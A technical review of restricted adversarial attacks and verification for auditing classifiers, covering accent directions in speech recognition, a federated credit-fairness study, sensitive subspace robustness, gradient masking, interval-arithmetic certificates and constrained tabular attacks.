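Verifiers can also time out before deciding whether a feature matters. VeriX then puts the feature in A, which keeps the guarantee but makes A larger. For a network with about 230,000 activations, De Palma and Urban spent about four hours per MNIST image and obtained sets of 452 pixels without finding any flips. Every pixel in these sets was there because the verifier had timed out, so the sets gave almost no information about which pixels mattered.

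Their alternative keeps undecided features in a separate group and leaves them free during later checks. On average over three images, this took 74 minutes and produced 207 pixels with an example of a flip and 249 undecided ones. The examples have a weaker interpretation because the undecided features were free when the flip occurred and might have been enough to cause it without the pixel under test.

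Much of the speed comes from a restricted attack. When the procedure adds a feature, the attack holds the most promising perturbation found so far fixed and searches over the new feature alone, from 128 starting points. On the traffic-sign network, adding this step cut the average time per image from 345 to 56 seconds.

### Controls, and a study of accents

The success rate of an attack on S is hard to interpret on its own. Attacking the remaining coordinates shows whether the decision depends on S in particular or whether changing almost any coordinates would flip it. Attacking all coordinates shows how vulnerable the model is overall, and if this flips few predictions, it suggests that the search may be weak. The margin for each input helps distinguish a prediction that relies on S from one that flips because the input was already close to the decision boundary.

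Attacking random sets of the same size shows how much of S's success is due to its size alone. In the credit model, {1, 3} is the second most effective of the six possible pairs. The comparison needs several random sets because their results vary. Even if S were no different from 19 random sets, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. The random sets should also match S as closely as possible in their units and number of yes/no columns.

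Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, used several such controls in a study of speech recognition. The model, Wav2Vec2-base, makes more mistakes with some English accents than with others. Parekh took 100 recordings for each of seven accents and found eight directions in one of the model's internal layers that predicted the speaker's accent with 96.3% accuracy. The layer has 768 dimensions. A projected gradient attack then added barely measurable noise to the recordings, under an l2 limit, with a reward for moving the internal representation along those eight directions. The table gives the share of words the model got wrong, averaged over the accents, and the gap between the best and worst accent:

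| Condition | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 32.7% | 21.3 points |
| attack without a reward for direction | 46.3% | 29.7 points |
| reward for eight random directions | 41.7% | 30.9 points |
| reward for the accent directions | 43.1% | 31.8 points |

Perturbing accent directions widens the gap by 10.5 points, or almost half. Perturbing random directions, as a control, widens it by 9.6 points, so only the remaining 0.9 points are evidence of an effect specific to accent.

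Unlike the random directions, the accent directions were also fitted to the data. Parekh therefore repeated the extraction with shuffled accent labels, which kept the fitting but removed the link to accent. The real accent directions produced more errors than random ones for six of the seven accents, by 1.3 points on average. The shuffled-label directions produced more errors than random ones for three accents, but 0.5 points fewer on average. The extra errors from the real directions therefore don't seem to come from fitting alone. The accent directions also gave a wider gap than random ones at the two other budgets Parekh tried, by 1.8 points at half the main budget and 4.8 points at five times it.

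These differences are small, and the study used only one random set of directions, drawn with a fixed seed. We don't know how much the gap varies between random sets, so the 0.9 points could be due to chance. Repeating the attack with, say, 20 random sets and 20 shuffles would show whether they are. The study also lacks the complementary test, an attack rewarded for moving along the other 760 directions.

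A successful attack shows that a decision depends on the chosen coordinates only if everything outside them stays fixed. Parekh's attack rewards movement along the accent directions but also allows movement in any other direction. The representation moved about twice as far along the accent directions as in the random condition, but the extra errors may still come partly from movement in other directions.

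Differences in margins could also explain some of the widening of the gap in error rates. The attack with the accent reward raised the error rate by 15.6 points for Indian speakers and 5.1 points for US speakers. If the model was already close to a mistake on more of the Indian recordings, the same disturbance would cause more errors there, even if the model used the accent directions in the same way for both groups.

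Parekh then tested the directions without an attack, by halving the representation's component along them. The gap grew slightly, from 21.3 to 21.7 points, and the average error rose from 32.7% to 33.0%. If the model's use of accent information caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk. Parekh attributes the result to the same directions also helping the model tell speech sounds apart. Halving the component along eight random directions would show whether so small a change needs an explanation.

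## Testing reliance on features linked to a protected attribute

A lender can leave age out of a credit model and still treat young applicants differently, because other columns carry information about age. Few 22-year-olds, for example, have held the same job for ten years. Wasif and colleagues attacked such columns to compare five ways of training a credit model. At every budget, the attack flipped less than half as many predictions in their proposed model as in one trained with adversarial debiasing, an older method. They suggest that their model carries less usable information about age, but the results also fit other explanations.

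### Columns held by different institutions

The credit study uses vertical federated learning, in which organisations that hold different features of the same people train one model without pooling their raw data. *VAFL* (2026) calls the organisation that holds the labels the active party and those that hold only features passive parties. In the credit study, a bank holds loan details and credit history, an employer holds job and housing details, and a credit bureau holds savings and collateral. A central server combines the embeddings these organisations send and predicts whether the applicant will default.

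No party sees all the columns, so none can easily check whether the combined model reconstructs age from them. A trusted party knows whether each applicant is under 25, but the model never receives this information.

Wasif and colleagues simulated this arrangement with German Credit, a public table of about 1,000 loan applicants with 20 columns. They implemented it as a single small network that takes all three parties' columns, so they could compute gradients for every column. In a real federation, the parties would have to cooperate to run the same attack.

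### Mediators and proxies

A mediator is a feature through which one thing affects another. Age affects how long people have been in their jobs, for instance, and job tenure may affect the risk of default. The study gives each column a role:

- **Non-descendants** are columns that a change in age would leave alone, such as the loan amount.
- **Permitted mediators** may respond to age, and a policy allows the model to use them.
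- **Forbidden proxies** may also respond to age, but the policy says the model should not rely on them.

Data can't determine which uses of a column are acceptable, so Wasif and colleagues want a named governance group to decide and record its reasons. In their experiments, they instead sort the columns by a statistical score. The trusted party counts how often each value of a column occurs in each age group and adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy. The score measures how strongly the column and age group are associated in these noisy counts. The 60% of columns with the highest scores form the mediator set M, and the top half of M become forbidden proxies. With 20 columns, that makes 12 mediators, six of them forbidden. The study's sensitivity tests seem to use the top 33% instead, or about seven columns, so the size of M in the attack is uncertain.

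In one example run, the forbidden proxies were employment duration, housing, and a column that combines marital status and sex. The permitted mediators included loan purpose and the number of existing credits. An illustrative policy elsewhere in the paper permits employment duration and forbids the number of dependants, which was a non-descendant in the example run. The roles therefore depend heavily on who assigns them and how.

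### A penalty for changed predictions

The proposed training method, SCC-VFL, tries to make the model's output stable when the columns in M change as they might for an applicant in the other age group. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. A generator network proposes new mediator values that would be plausible for the other age group, and leaves the non-descendants alone.
2. The server scores both the original record x and the edited record x′.
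3. The training loss grows with the difference between the two scores.
4. An adversary, another network, tries to guess the age group from what the parties send. Training adjusts the model to make this harder.

Leaving out the terms for the generator and the adversary, the loss is

prediction loss + λ · average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the model's score and λ sets the weight of the consistency penalty.

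According to the description of the method, the generator leaves forbidden proxies unchanged. But in the equations it edits every column in M, and the examples include edits to employment and housing, which are both forbidden proxies in the example run. The penalty therefore seems to cover both permitted and forbidden columns.

A model can avoid this penalty and still be easy to attack. In the earlier credit model, x₁ has a weight of 2 and x₃ a weight of 0.5. If the generator raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₃ by 0.4, the effects cancel and the penalty is zero. An attack on the same two columns is not limited to the generator's changes, and it flips the applicant with a score of 0.9 at a budget of 0.36. The attack is therefore a useful extra test of the training.

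### The attack results

The attack could change only the coordinates in M, including forbidden proxies. Wasif and colleagues ran it for 20 steps of size ε/5 and counted how often it flipped the model's original prediction. They averaged the results over 30 random seeds, with about 300 people in each test set.

They compared SCC-VFL with four other methods. Adversarial debiasing uses an adversary that guesses age, but no consistency penalty. The other three penalise changed predictions without using an adversary: one edits all columns, one edits only M, and one shuffles the values in M. The table gives the share of predictions that the attack flipped, along with each model's log loss (its average cross-entropy) before the attack:

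| Training method | Log loss | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.713 | 2.24% | 5.97% | 11.41% | 21.67% |
| Consistency, all columns edited | 0.631 | 1.94% | 5.14% | 10.36% | 20.64% |
| Consistency, M edited | 0.611 | 2.09% | 5.36% | 10.37% | 20.11% |
| Consistency, M shuffled | 0.575 | 1.28% | 3.50% | 7.54% | 15.02% |
| SCC-VFL | 0.568 | 1.03% | 2.44% | 4.53% | 9.30% |

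The attack's flip rate is nearly proportional to its budget ε, as expected when the density of margins near zero is roughly constant. A tenfold increase in ε multiplies the flips by 9.0 for SCC-VFL and by 9.7 for adversarial debiasing. Each 0.01 of budget flips 0.45% to 0.52% of predictions for SCC-VFL and 1.08% to 1.19% for adversarial debiasing. The results at the four budgets therefore add little beyond a comparison of two slopes. The flip rate for SCC-VFL at a budget of 0.20 matches the rate for adversarial debiasing at about 0.08.

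Differences between seeds can't explain the gap between SCC-VFL and the next best method at the largest budget. SCC-VFL averages 9.30% over the 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.29 points, while the next best method averages 15.02%, with a standard deviation of 2.89 points. At ε = 0.02, the two methods differ by a quarter of a percentage point, which is less than one person in a test set of 300. All the runs draw on the same 1,000 applicants, so they don't show how the methods would compare on another lender's data.

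### Other explanations for the lower rate

The attack can succeed less often simply because fewer scores lie near the decision boundary. If columns outside M, such as loan amount, spread a linear model's scores twice as widely, the attack flips about half as many predictions, even though the weights on M are unchanged.

A model can also have few borderline cases because it approves almost everyone. German Credit contains 700 good and 300 bad risks, so a model that predicts "good" for everyone is 70% accurate, and its prediction never changes. SCC-VFL's accuracy was 72.2%, and the other four methods reached 71.8% to 73.5%. The share of applicants that each model classifies as bad risks would show whether this matters, but Wasif and colleagues don't report it.

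The attack may also have succeeded more often on some models because they had overfitted the training data and responded too sharply to all their inputs. At ε = 0.20, ranking the models by attack success gives the same order as ranking them by log loss, although log loss has nothing to do with age. Giving every applicant a 30% chance of default would produce a log loss of 0.611. Adversarial debiasing did considerably worse, which suggests that it made confident but wrong predictions for many applicants. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are five models and SCC-VFL's scores received an extra calibration step that can lower log loss without changing any prediction.

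An attack on the non-descendants would help decide between these explanations. If SCC-VFL is less sensitive to all features, that attack should also succeed about half as often as it does against adversarial debiasing. If training reduced the response to M in particular, the difference should be smaller or absent. The study reports no attack on the non-descendants, on random sets of columns or on all columns, and no margins for individual applicants.

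Training and attack also share the same columns. A model that has learned to ignore edits to M should resist an attack on M, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of change. But the overlap can't fully explain the result, because the method that edits only M also trains on the attacked columns, and the attack still flipped 20.11% of its predictions. Adversarial debiasing alone gave 21.67%. Either the penalty and the adversary work much better together than apart, or the models differ in some other way. One possible difference is training length. The main text sets a limit of 150 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data) for SCC-VFL and up to 80 for the other methods, while the appendix gives all of them 300 on German Credit.

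### Did the consistency penalty do the work?

Wasif and colleagues varied the weight λ while keeping the other settings fixed. If the penalty makes predictions more stable, the average difference between the original and edited scores should shrink as λ grows. It grew instead:

| λ | Average score difference | Accuracy | Flips under the generator's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0017 | 71.87% | 0% |
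| 0.4 | 0.0020 | 71.87% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.0024 | 71.87% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.0027 | 71.87% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 0.0031 | 71.87% | 0% |

A separate test suggests the opposite. Removing the penalty raised the score difference from 0.0045 to 0.0076 and the flip rate under the generator's edits from 0.11% to 0.63%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. It states that the sensitivity tests used 30 seeds, but their flip rates are consistent with five seeds of 300 people each, so the rates are probably less precise than they appear.

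The training schedule may explain why λ made so little difference. On German Credit, the consistency penalty is off for the first 40 epochs. Training lasted 40.1 epochs on average in the runs that measured computing time, so the penalty would have been on briefly, if at all. Training stops after 35 epochs without improvement, so a 40-epoch run would have reached its best result around epoch 5, long before the penalty starts. If the attacked models followed the same schedule, the penalty can't be the main reason for their lower flip rate.

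The score difference is also a poor measure of stability, because it depends on how large the generator's edits are. Tighter regularisation of the generator cut the difference from 0.0037 to 0.0018 with no change in accuracy, but the model may have been just as sensitive and the edits smaller. The paper's headline result, a reduction of up to 98% in flips, has the same weakness, because the methods edit the records differently. In one example, the method that edits all columns moved the mediators about twice as far as SCC-VFL did. The restricted attack avoids this problem by giving every model the same budget, but none of the tests that remove or vary parts of SCC-VFL includes attack results.

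### From linked columns to age

Age is not an input, so no attack on this model can change it. A flip shows that the decision depends on columns associated with age, but some of that dependence may be legitimate. For example, a lender might want its model to respond to an applicant's existing debts, which are a permitted mediator in the example run.

The free set M combines permitted columns and forbidden proxies, so a lower success rate doesn't show which of them the model uses less. Suppose the absolute weights total 3 on the permitted columns and 1 on the forbidden proxies. If training lowers the permitted total to 1 but doesn't change the forbidden total, the weight on M falls by half, while the forbidden share of it rises from a quarter to a half. Attacking the forbidden proxies alone would show that the weight on them hasn't fallen.

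Small budgets can also miss the changes that matter most. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which sex affects education, and both affect income:

education = sex + u
income = sex + 2 · education + v

Sex is 1 for men and 0 for women, while u and v stand for personal talents. A man with education 1 and income 1 has u = 0 and v = −2. If he were a woman with the same talents, he would have education 0 and income −2. An attack that can change education and income by at most 0.2 cannot produce that record. In the credit study, too, a different age might change job tenure by far more than the attack allowed. The attack can also combine changes that no difference in age would produce.

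A more complete search tries small changes to the actual record and to the record the same person would have with another value of the protected attribute. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) proves that a model that is stable under these changes is counterfactually fair (its output doesn't depend on the person's protected attribute) and robust to small changes. The converse doesn't hold, so even perfect resistance to a restricted attack wouldn't establish counterfactual fairness.

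Ehyaei and colleagues used a method of this kind to train logistic regressions on income and criminal-justice records. It left fewer people with a similar counterpart who received a different decision than the three other training methods they tested did. Accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training. The method needs a causal model to construct the counterfactual records. They estimated a linear model from the data, and its errors would carry over into the test.

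Wasif and colleagues also measured the remaining information about age directly, by training a classifier to predict the age group from the network's internal numbers. The test data was split equally between the groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 57.9% of the time for SCC-VFL and 62.0% to 62.5% for the other methods. Some information about age therefore remains, though this test can't show whether the model uses it.

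They caution that a model can be "consistently discriminatory" if the policy permits the wrong columns, and that stable individual decisions don't guarantee equal outcomes for groups. In their larger experiment, a model predicted income from 60,000 California census records, with race as the protected attribute. SCC-VFL reduced flips under the generator's edits from 0.79% to 0.20%, but the largest gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions stayed at about 0.58. They describe the attack results as empirical robustness, with no formal guarantee.

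In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) found a similar separation in models that predict income without using sex as an input. Training against projected gradient attacks made the models more accurate under attack. Adding an explicit limit on the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions then cut that difference by about another half. They conclude that no single fairness measure can replace a full audit of how a model treats each group.

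### Learning the directions to protect

SCC-VFL protects a chosen set of columns. An earlier method, sensitive subspace robustness, instead learns directions that can mix many columns and trains the model against attacks along them. In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) modelled the method on correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers matching CVs under names typical of different ethnic groups and compare the responses.

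Their main tabular test used Adult, a set of about 45,000 census records, to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They first trained a logistic regression to predict sex from the other columns. Its weight vector is a direction along which men's and women's records tend to differ. This direction and those of the sex and race columns, which the income model receives as inputs, span a three-dimensional sensitive subspace.

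For each training record x with label y, the attack looks for the x′ that maximises

loss(x′, y) − λ · D(x, x′)

where D is the squared length of the part of the change that lies outside the sensitive subspace. Here λ is the price of moving outside it, and the algorithm adjusts λ to keep the average D close to a small budget. Movement inside the subspace is free. Training then lowers the model's loss at the altered records, which encourages it to give the correct answer there as well as a stable one. The restricted attack in the credit study does roughly the opposite with its limits: it caps every change inside the free set and forbids all others.

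In a linear model, only a weight of zero along a sensitive direction stops the attacker from raising the loss without limit. The method might therefore seem equivalent to deleting the sensitive directions from the data. Yurochkin and colleagues tested that alternative too. The table shows averages over ten splits of the data, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two income classes:

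| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same decision for every combination of sex and race | Same decision as husband and as wife | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 17.9 points |
| Sensitive directions deleted | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 14.5 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 8.2 points |
| Sensitive subspace robustness | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 6.8 points |

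The last column shows the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identifies high and low earners. Adversarial debiasing more than halved this gap, but changing only a person's recorded sex or race altered more decisions than it did with ordinary training. A method can therefore improve a group measure while making individual decisions less stable.

The test with husbands and wives is the most informative because it goes beyond the changes used in training. It isn't fully independent, since "husband" and "wife" strongly indicate sex and so probably have large weights in the learned direction. But deleting the same directions improved the result by only two points, compared with 8.6 for the full method. The small budget for changes outside the subspace may explain much of the difference. Balanced accuracy fell by four points.

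A second experiment shows that a test can make a method look better than it is if the method was trained on the same changes. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to score words as positive or negative and checked whether it scored names typical of white and African-American people differently. As a separate check, they compared its scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food.

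| Source of the sensitive directions | Race gap in names | Gender gap in names | Gap between cuisines |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| a separate list of baby names | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| the 94 names used in the test | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Directions taken from the test names gave the smallest gaps on those names, but the gap between the cuisines was almost five times as large as with directions from the longer list. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting. The credit study has no equivalent of the cuisine test, so its low success rate on M could partly reflect the same effect.

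### Later tests and stronger guarantees

Sensitive subspace robustness did less well in a newer comparison on Adult. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) compared each person's predicted probability with a weighted average for similar people. The two differed by more than half a percentage point for 50.0% of the test set with sensitive subspace robustness, 19.4% with SenSeI (a successor from 2020), and about 18% with the paper's own method. Sensitive subspace robustness still had the highest balanced accuracy of the eight methods and settings compared, at 76.7%.

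That failure is less serious than it sounds. Zhao and Ng train their own method to reduce this kind of difference, while sensitive subspace robustness has a different training objective. They also define similarity broadly. At the distance they use, 5% to 10% of all pairs of people count as similar, so a typical person in the test set has hundreds of neighbours. A model's output for one person may justifiably differ slightly from the average for such a large group.

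*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the same idea to text by training a language model to behave similarly on a task when only the demographic information in the prompt changes. The training can't require identical answers, because two differently worded replies may be equally good.

Other work aims to prove that a network is fair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a network that already treats people fairly and randomises the sensitive feature during training so that each update preserves this. For the credit model, a proof that covered only changes to age would be trivial because age is not an input, so a useful proof would have to cover the linked columns. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes partway by letting one ordinary column vary along with the sensitive attributes. On Adult, two people count as similar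 if their weekly working hours differ by at most one. An auditor can judge whether a difference of one hour should matter, but would find it harder to judge a budget of 0.20 on a column of category codes.

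## How a measured success rate can be too low or too high

An attack can miss input changes that would flip a prediction, which makes its success rate too low. It can also flip predictions with inputs that could never occur, such as an applicant whose housing code lies between "rents" and "owns". Counting these flips makes the rate too high as a measure of how the model treats real applicants. A single study can contain both errors, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

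### Gradients that vanish

A projected gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient to change an image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested this on 500 marked and 500 empty ballot bubbles. At the attack's first step, the gradient was exactly zero for all 500 marked bubbles on a small convolutional network, and for all 1,000 bubbles on a larger network, ResNet-20. An attack that starts from the original image can't change those images, so the networks would look perfectly robust on them even if they were fragile.

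Rounding can make every slope zero. With cross-entropy, every slope contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In a two-class model, p depends on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 5 makes 1 − p about 0.007, and a gap of 18 makes it about 0.000000015. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so at a gap of 18 the computer rounds p to exactly 1, which makes 1 − p and every slope zero.

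An attack that uses the raw score gap as its loss avoids these floating-point errors because the gap keeps its ordinary gradient. With two classes, the gap and cross-entropy otherwise give the same gradient signs, so the auditor loses nothing by switching to the gap. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls such errors a fundamental reason why attacks with cross-entropy fail.

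Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it has other causes. Some models contain operations without a usable gradient, such as rounding the input. Others have random components that change the gradient from run to run, or computations so deep that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to the masking defeated six of them completely and the seventh partly. If a model has random components, for example, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

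### More steps and other attacks

The simplest way to check a search is to run it longer. *MemLoss* (2025) did this for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. More steps of the same attack would evidently not help. But accuracy would also stay flat if the attack's gradient were zero, so the auditor should also change the loss and the starting points.

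The loss curve isn't a reliable guide either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 clothing images per model and found that adversarially trained networks with clearly different robustness had similar average loss curves.

Doldo and colleagues found that an attack with adaptive step sizes can also do worse than one with a fixed step size. One CIFAR-10 network kept 70.1% accuracy under the adaptive attack, compared with 59.1% under the fixed-step attack. Counting an input as flipped if any of several attacks succeeds avoids having to guess which attack is best. Doldo and colleagues also note that three popular attack libraries don't check for success during the run, so they can miss a flip that a later step undoes.

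### Why the unlimited-budget check breaks down

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. Four still work for restricted attacks, at least in part:

| Warning sign | Does it apply to a restricted attack? |
|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many steps | yes |
| An attack without gradients does better than one with gradients | yes, if both use the same free set |
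| Random sampling finds flips that the attack missed | yes, and it works best when few coordinates are free |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | only if the rate falls |
| An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success | no |

Running a full attack, which can change every input coordinate, with an unlimited budget is a very useful check because accuracy should fall to zero. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a network whose accuracy fell from 44.83% at ε = 8/255 to 8.12% at 64/255 and to zero with an unlimited budget. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a network trained with a defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept some accuracy even with an unlimited budget, so the attack's search must have failed.

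A restricted attack's success rate can level off below 100% even if its search is perfect, because the fixed coordinates may prevent some inputs from being flipped at any budget. Dohmatob and colleagues make the same point about subspaces. For example, if changing income can lower a credit score by at most 0.4, and 30% of applicants have scores above 0.4, the success rate of a perfect attack on income levels off at 70%. But a poor search could also make the success rate level off there.

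Running the same code with every coordinate free and no budget limit is still worthwhile, because a success rate below 100% then reveals a fault in the code or the gradients. But an attack that reaches 100% in this test can still fail when restricted to S, because it may have succeeded by changing coordinates outside S.

A more direct test copies the values in S from other records. If giving an applicant another person's income and savings flips the prediction, an attack on those columns with an unlimited budget should also find a flip. If the attack levels off at 70%, but values copied from 200 random records flip the predictions of 78% of applicants, the attack must have missed flips for at least 8% of all applicants. If copying flips only 66%, the test gives no evidence of a fault in the attack, but it doesn't rule one out.

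Passing all the checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation, but attacks that averaged the gradient over the noise still broke it.

### Searching without gradients

Gradient attacks are hard to carry out on tables whose columns must obey rules. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) studied four such datasets in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, covering web addresses, loans, network traffic and intensive-care patients. Their attack, CAPGD, improves on C-PGD, an earlier attack that subtracts a penalty from the loss for each rule violation. CAPGD also halves its step size when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous step, starts from both the original record and a random one, and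 repairs some violations after every step.

C-PGD's step size follows a fixed schedule, starting at ε/10 and shrinking tenfold at each stage. If every step has its scheduled length, ten steps cover only 11% of the budget. This may explain much of C-PGD's weakness, though the other changes also matter.

Simonetto and colleagues compared both with MOEVA, which needs no gradients. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to changing the prediction with small changes and few broken rules. The table shows accuracy on the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, with an l2 budget of 0.5:

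| Data and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% |
| Network traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| Network traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

On the traffic data, neither gradient attack flipped any predictions, although MOEVA flipped every prediction of one network. On the loan data, CAPGD did better than MOEVA against the two networks shown, worse against two others, and about the same against the fifth. Across all the data and networks, CAPGD flipped 477 records that MOEVA missed, and MOEVA flipped 953 that CAPGD missed. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combine them in an attack called CAA, which runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

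MOEVA's success rate can also be too low if the attack runs for too few rounds. On the traffic data, the RLN network kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 rounds of evolution, less than 40% after 200, and 0% after 1,000.

### Trying every combination

With two or three free coordinates, an auditor may be able to test every combination of values instead of using a more sophisticated search. Image files store whole numbers, so a budget of 8/255 allows at most 17 values per free coordinate. That makes 289 combinations for two coordinates, 4,913 for three and about 1.4 million for five. Testing all of them determines whether any image within the budget that the file format can store makes the attack succeed.

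Columns with a few categories are just as convenient. Six columns with five categories each have 15,625 combinations, and every value in them occurs in real records.

For continuous columns, a grid leaves gaps between its points. In the linear credit model with S = {1, 3} and ε = 0.3, a grid spaced 0.1 apart has 49 points, and the lowest score on it is 0.15. Every point in the box is within 0.05 of some grid point in each coordinate, so its score is at most 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 lower than that grid point's. Every score in the box is therefore at least 0.025, and the decision can't flip. The same argument works for a neural network if the auditor has a proven limit on how steeply its score can change.

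Random sampling covers the box well when few coordinates are free, but soon becomes too sparse as more are added. A sample of 100,000 points is about as dense as a grid with 316 points per axis for two free coordinates, 46 for three, and only about three for ten.

### Certificates by interval arithmetic

An attack's measured success rate is a lower bound on the true rate. Certificates, which prove that no allowed perturbation flips a given prediction, provide an upper bound. If an attack flips 30% of predictions and certificates cover 55%, the true rate lies between 30% and 45%.

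The simplest certificates use intervals. Take a network with three inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃)
score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

ReLU, the function max(0, ·), replaces negative sums with zero. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the hidden units have the values 1.5 and 0.3, so the score is 0.5 and the model approves the application. The attacker may change x₁ and x₂ by up to 0.08.

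1. The interval for x₁ runs from 0.52 to 0.68 and that for x₂ from 0.42 to 0.58. The value of x₃ stays at 0.2.
2. The sum in h₁ is lowest when x₁ and x₂ are both at their minimum: 1.04 + 0.42 − 0.2 = 1.26. Its highest value is 1.74.
3. The sum in h₂ is lowest when x₁ is at its minimum and x₂ at its maximum: 0.52 − 0.58 + 0.2 = 0.14. Its highest value is 0.46.
4. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
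5. The score is at least 1.26 − 0.46 − 0.7 = 0.10.

The score stays positive, so no change to x₁ and x₂ within this budget can flip the approval. At larger budgets, the interval bound becomes too pessimistic:

| ε | Sum in h₁ | Sum in h₂ | Lowest score by intervals | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.26 to 1.74 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.12 | 1.14 to 1.86 | 0.06 to 0.54 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
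| 0.16 | 1.02 to 1.98 | −0.02 to 0.62 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.17 | 0.99 to 2.01 | −0.04 to 0.64 | −0.35 | −0.01 |

At ε = 0.12, the interval bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which requires a high x₁. No single input can have both, so the negative bound does not show whether a flip exists.

Verifiers tighten the bound by tracking how each hidden unit depends on the inputs. At ε = 0.12, both sums stay positive, so the score equals x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.7 throughout the box. Its lowest value is 0.5 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.14, which proves the approval is safe.

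At ε = 0.16, the sum in h₂ can be positive or negative, and a verifier can treat the two cases separately. If it is positive, the formula above gives a score of at least 0.02. If it is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 1.02 − 0.7 = 0.32. In larger networks, verifiers typically enclose each uncertain unit between two straight lines and split into cases only where the resulting bound is too loose.

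Verification should take less computation when few inputs are free. If x₃ were also free, the sum in h₂ could already change sign at ε = 0.12, and the verifier might have to check two cases. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases.

A verifier can also split the box into smaller ones. At ε = 0.12, halving the intervals for x₁ and x₂ gives four boxes, and plain interval arithmetic proves a score of at least 0.02 in each. Halving every free interval once produces four boxes for two coordinates, 32 for five and about 281 trillion for 48. These arguments are based on how the methods work, not on measurements. The bounds can still loosen at every layer of a deep network, even when few inputs are free.

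A certificate for the full attack covers every free set at the same budget, but it can be stricter than necessary. In this example, a certificate exists for {1, 2} at ε = 0.12, but no full certificate does, because changing all three inputs lowers the score to −0.10.

### Records that could not exist

The measured success rate on tabular data can also be too high, because an attack with a small budget can change category codes to fractions that no real record contains. For example, if a table codes housing as 0 for "rents" and 1 for "owns", changing 0 to 0.1 might flip a decision that changing it to 1 would not.

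Some of the flips in the credit study by Wasif and colleagues may depend on such values, because the free columns in their example run included housing and marital status.

Another common encoding, one-hot, gives each category its own column, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. An attack can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). Setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 makes the record valid again, but below ε = 0.5 the original category's entry is always still the largest, so the attack can't change the category.

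An l2 budget has a similar problem. Switching one category changes two entries by 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A budget of 0.5 is too small for even one switch, while a budget of 5 allows 12. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that attacks must either severely restrict changes to categories or allow disproportionately large perturbations.

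Columns can also depend on each other. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. If only the total is free, no valid change exists. If only mortgage debt is free, the total has to change too, although it lies outside S. An auditor should therefore add such calculated columns to S and recompute them after every step, rather than let the attack choose their values.

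Other columns are immutable (an attacker can't change them). Dyrmishi and colleagues note that attacks usually handle these columns with a mask, which makes the attacks restricted. For the loan data, for example, Simonetto and colleagues hold constant the 19 of 47 features that the lender controls.

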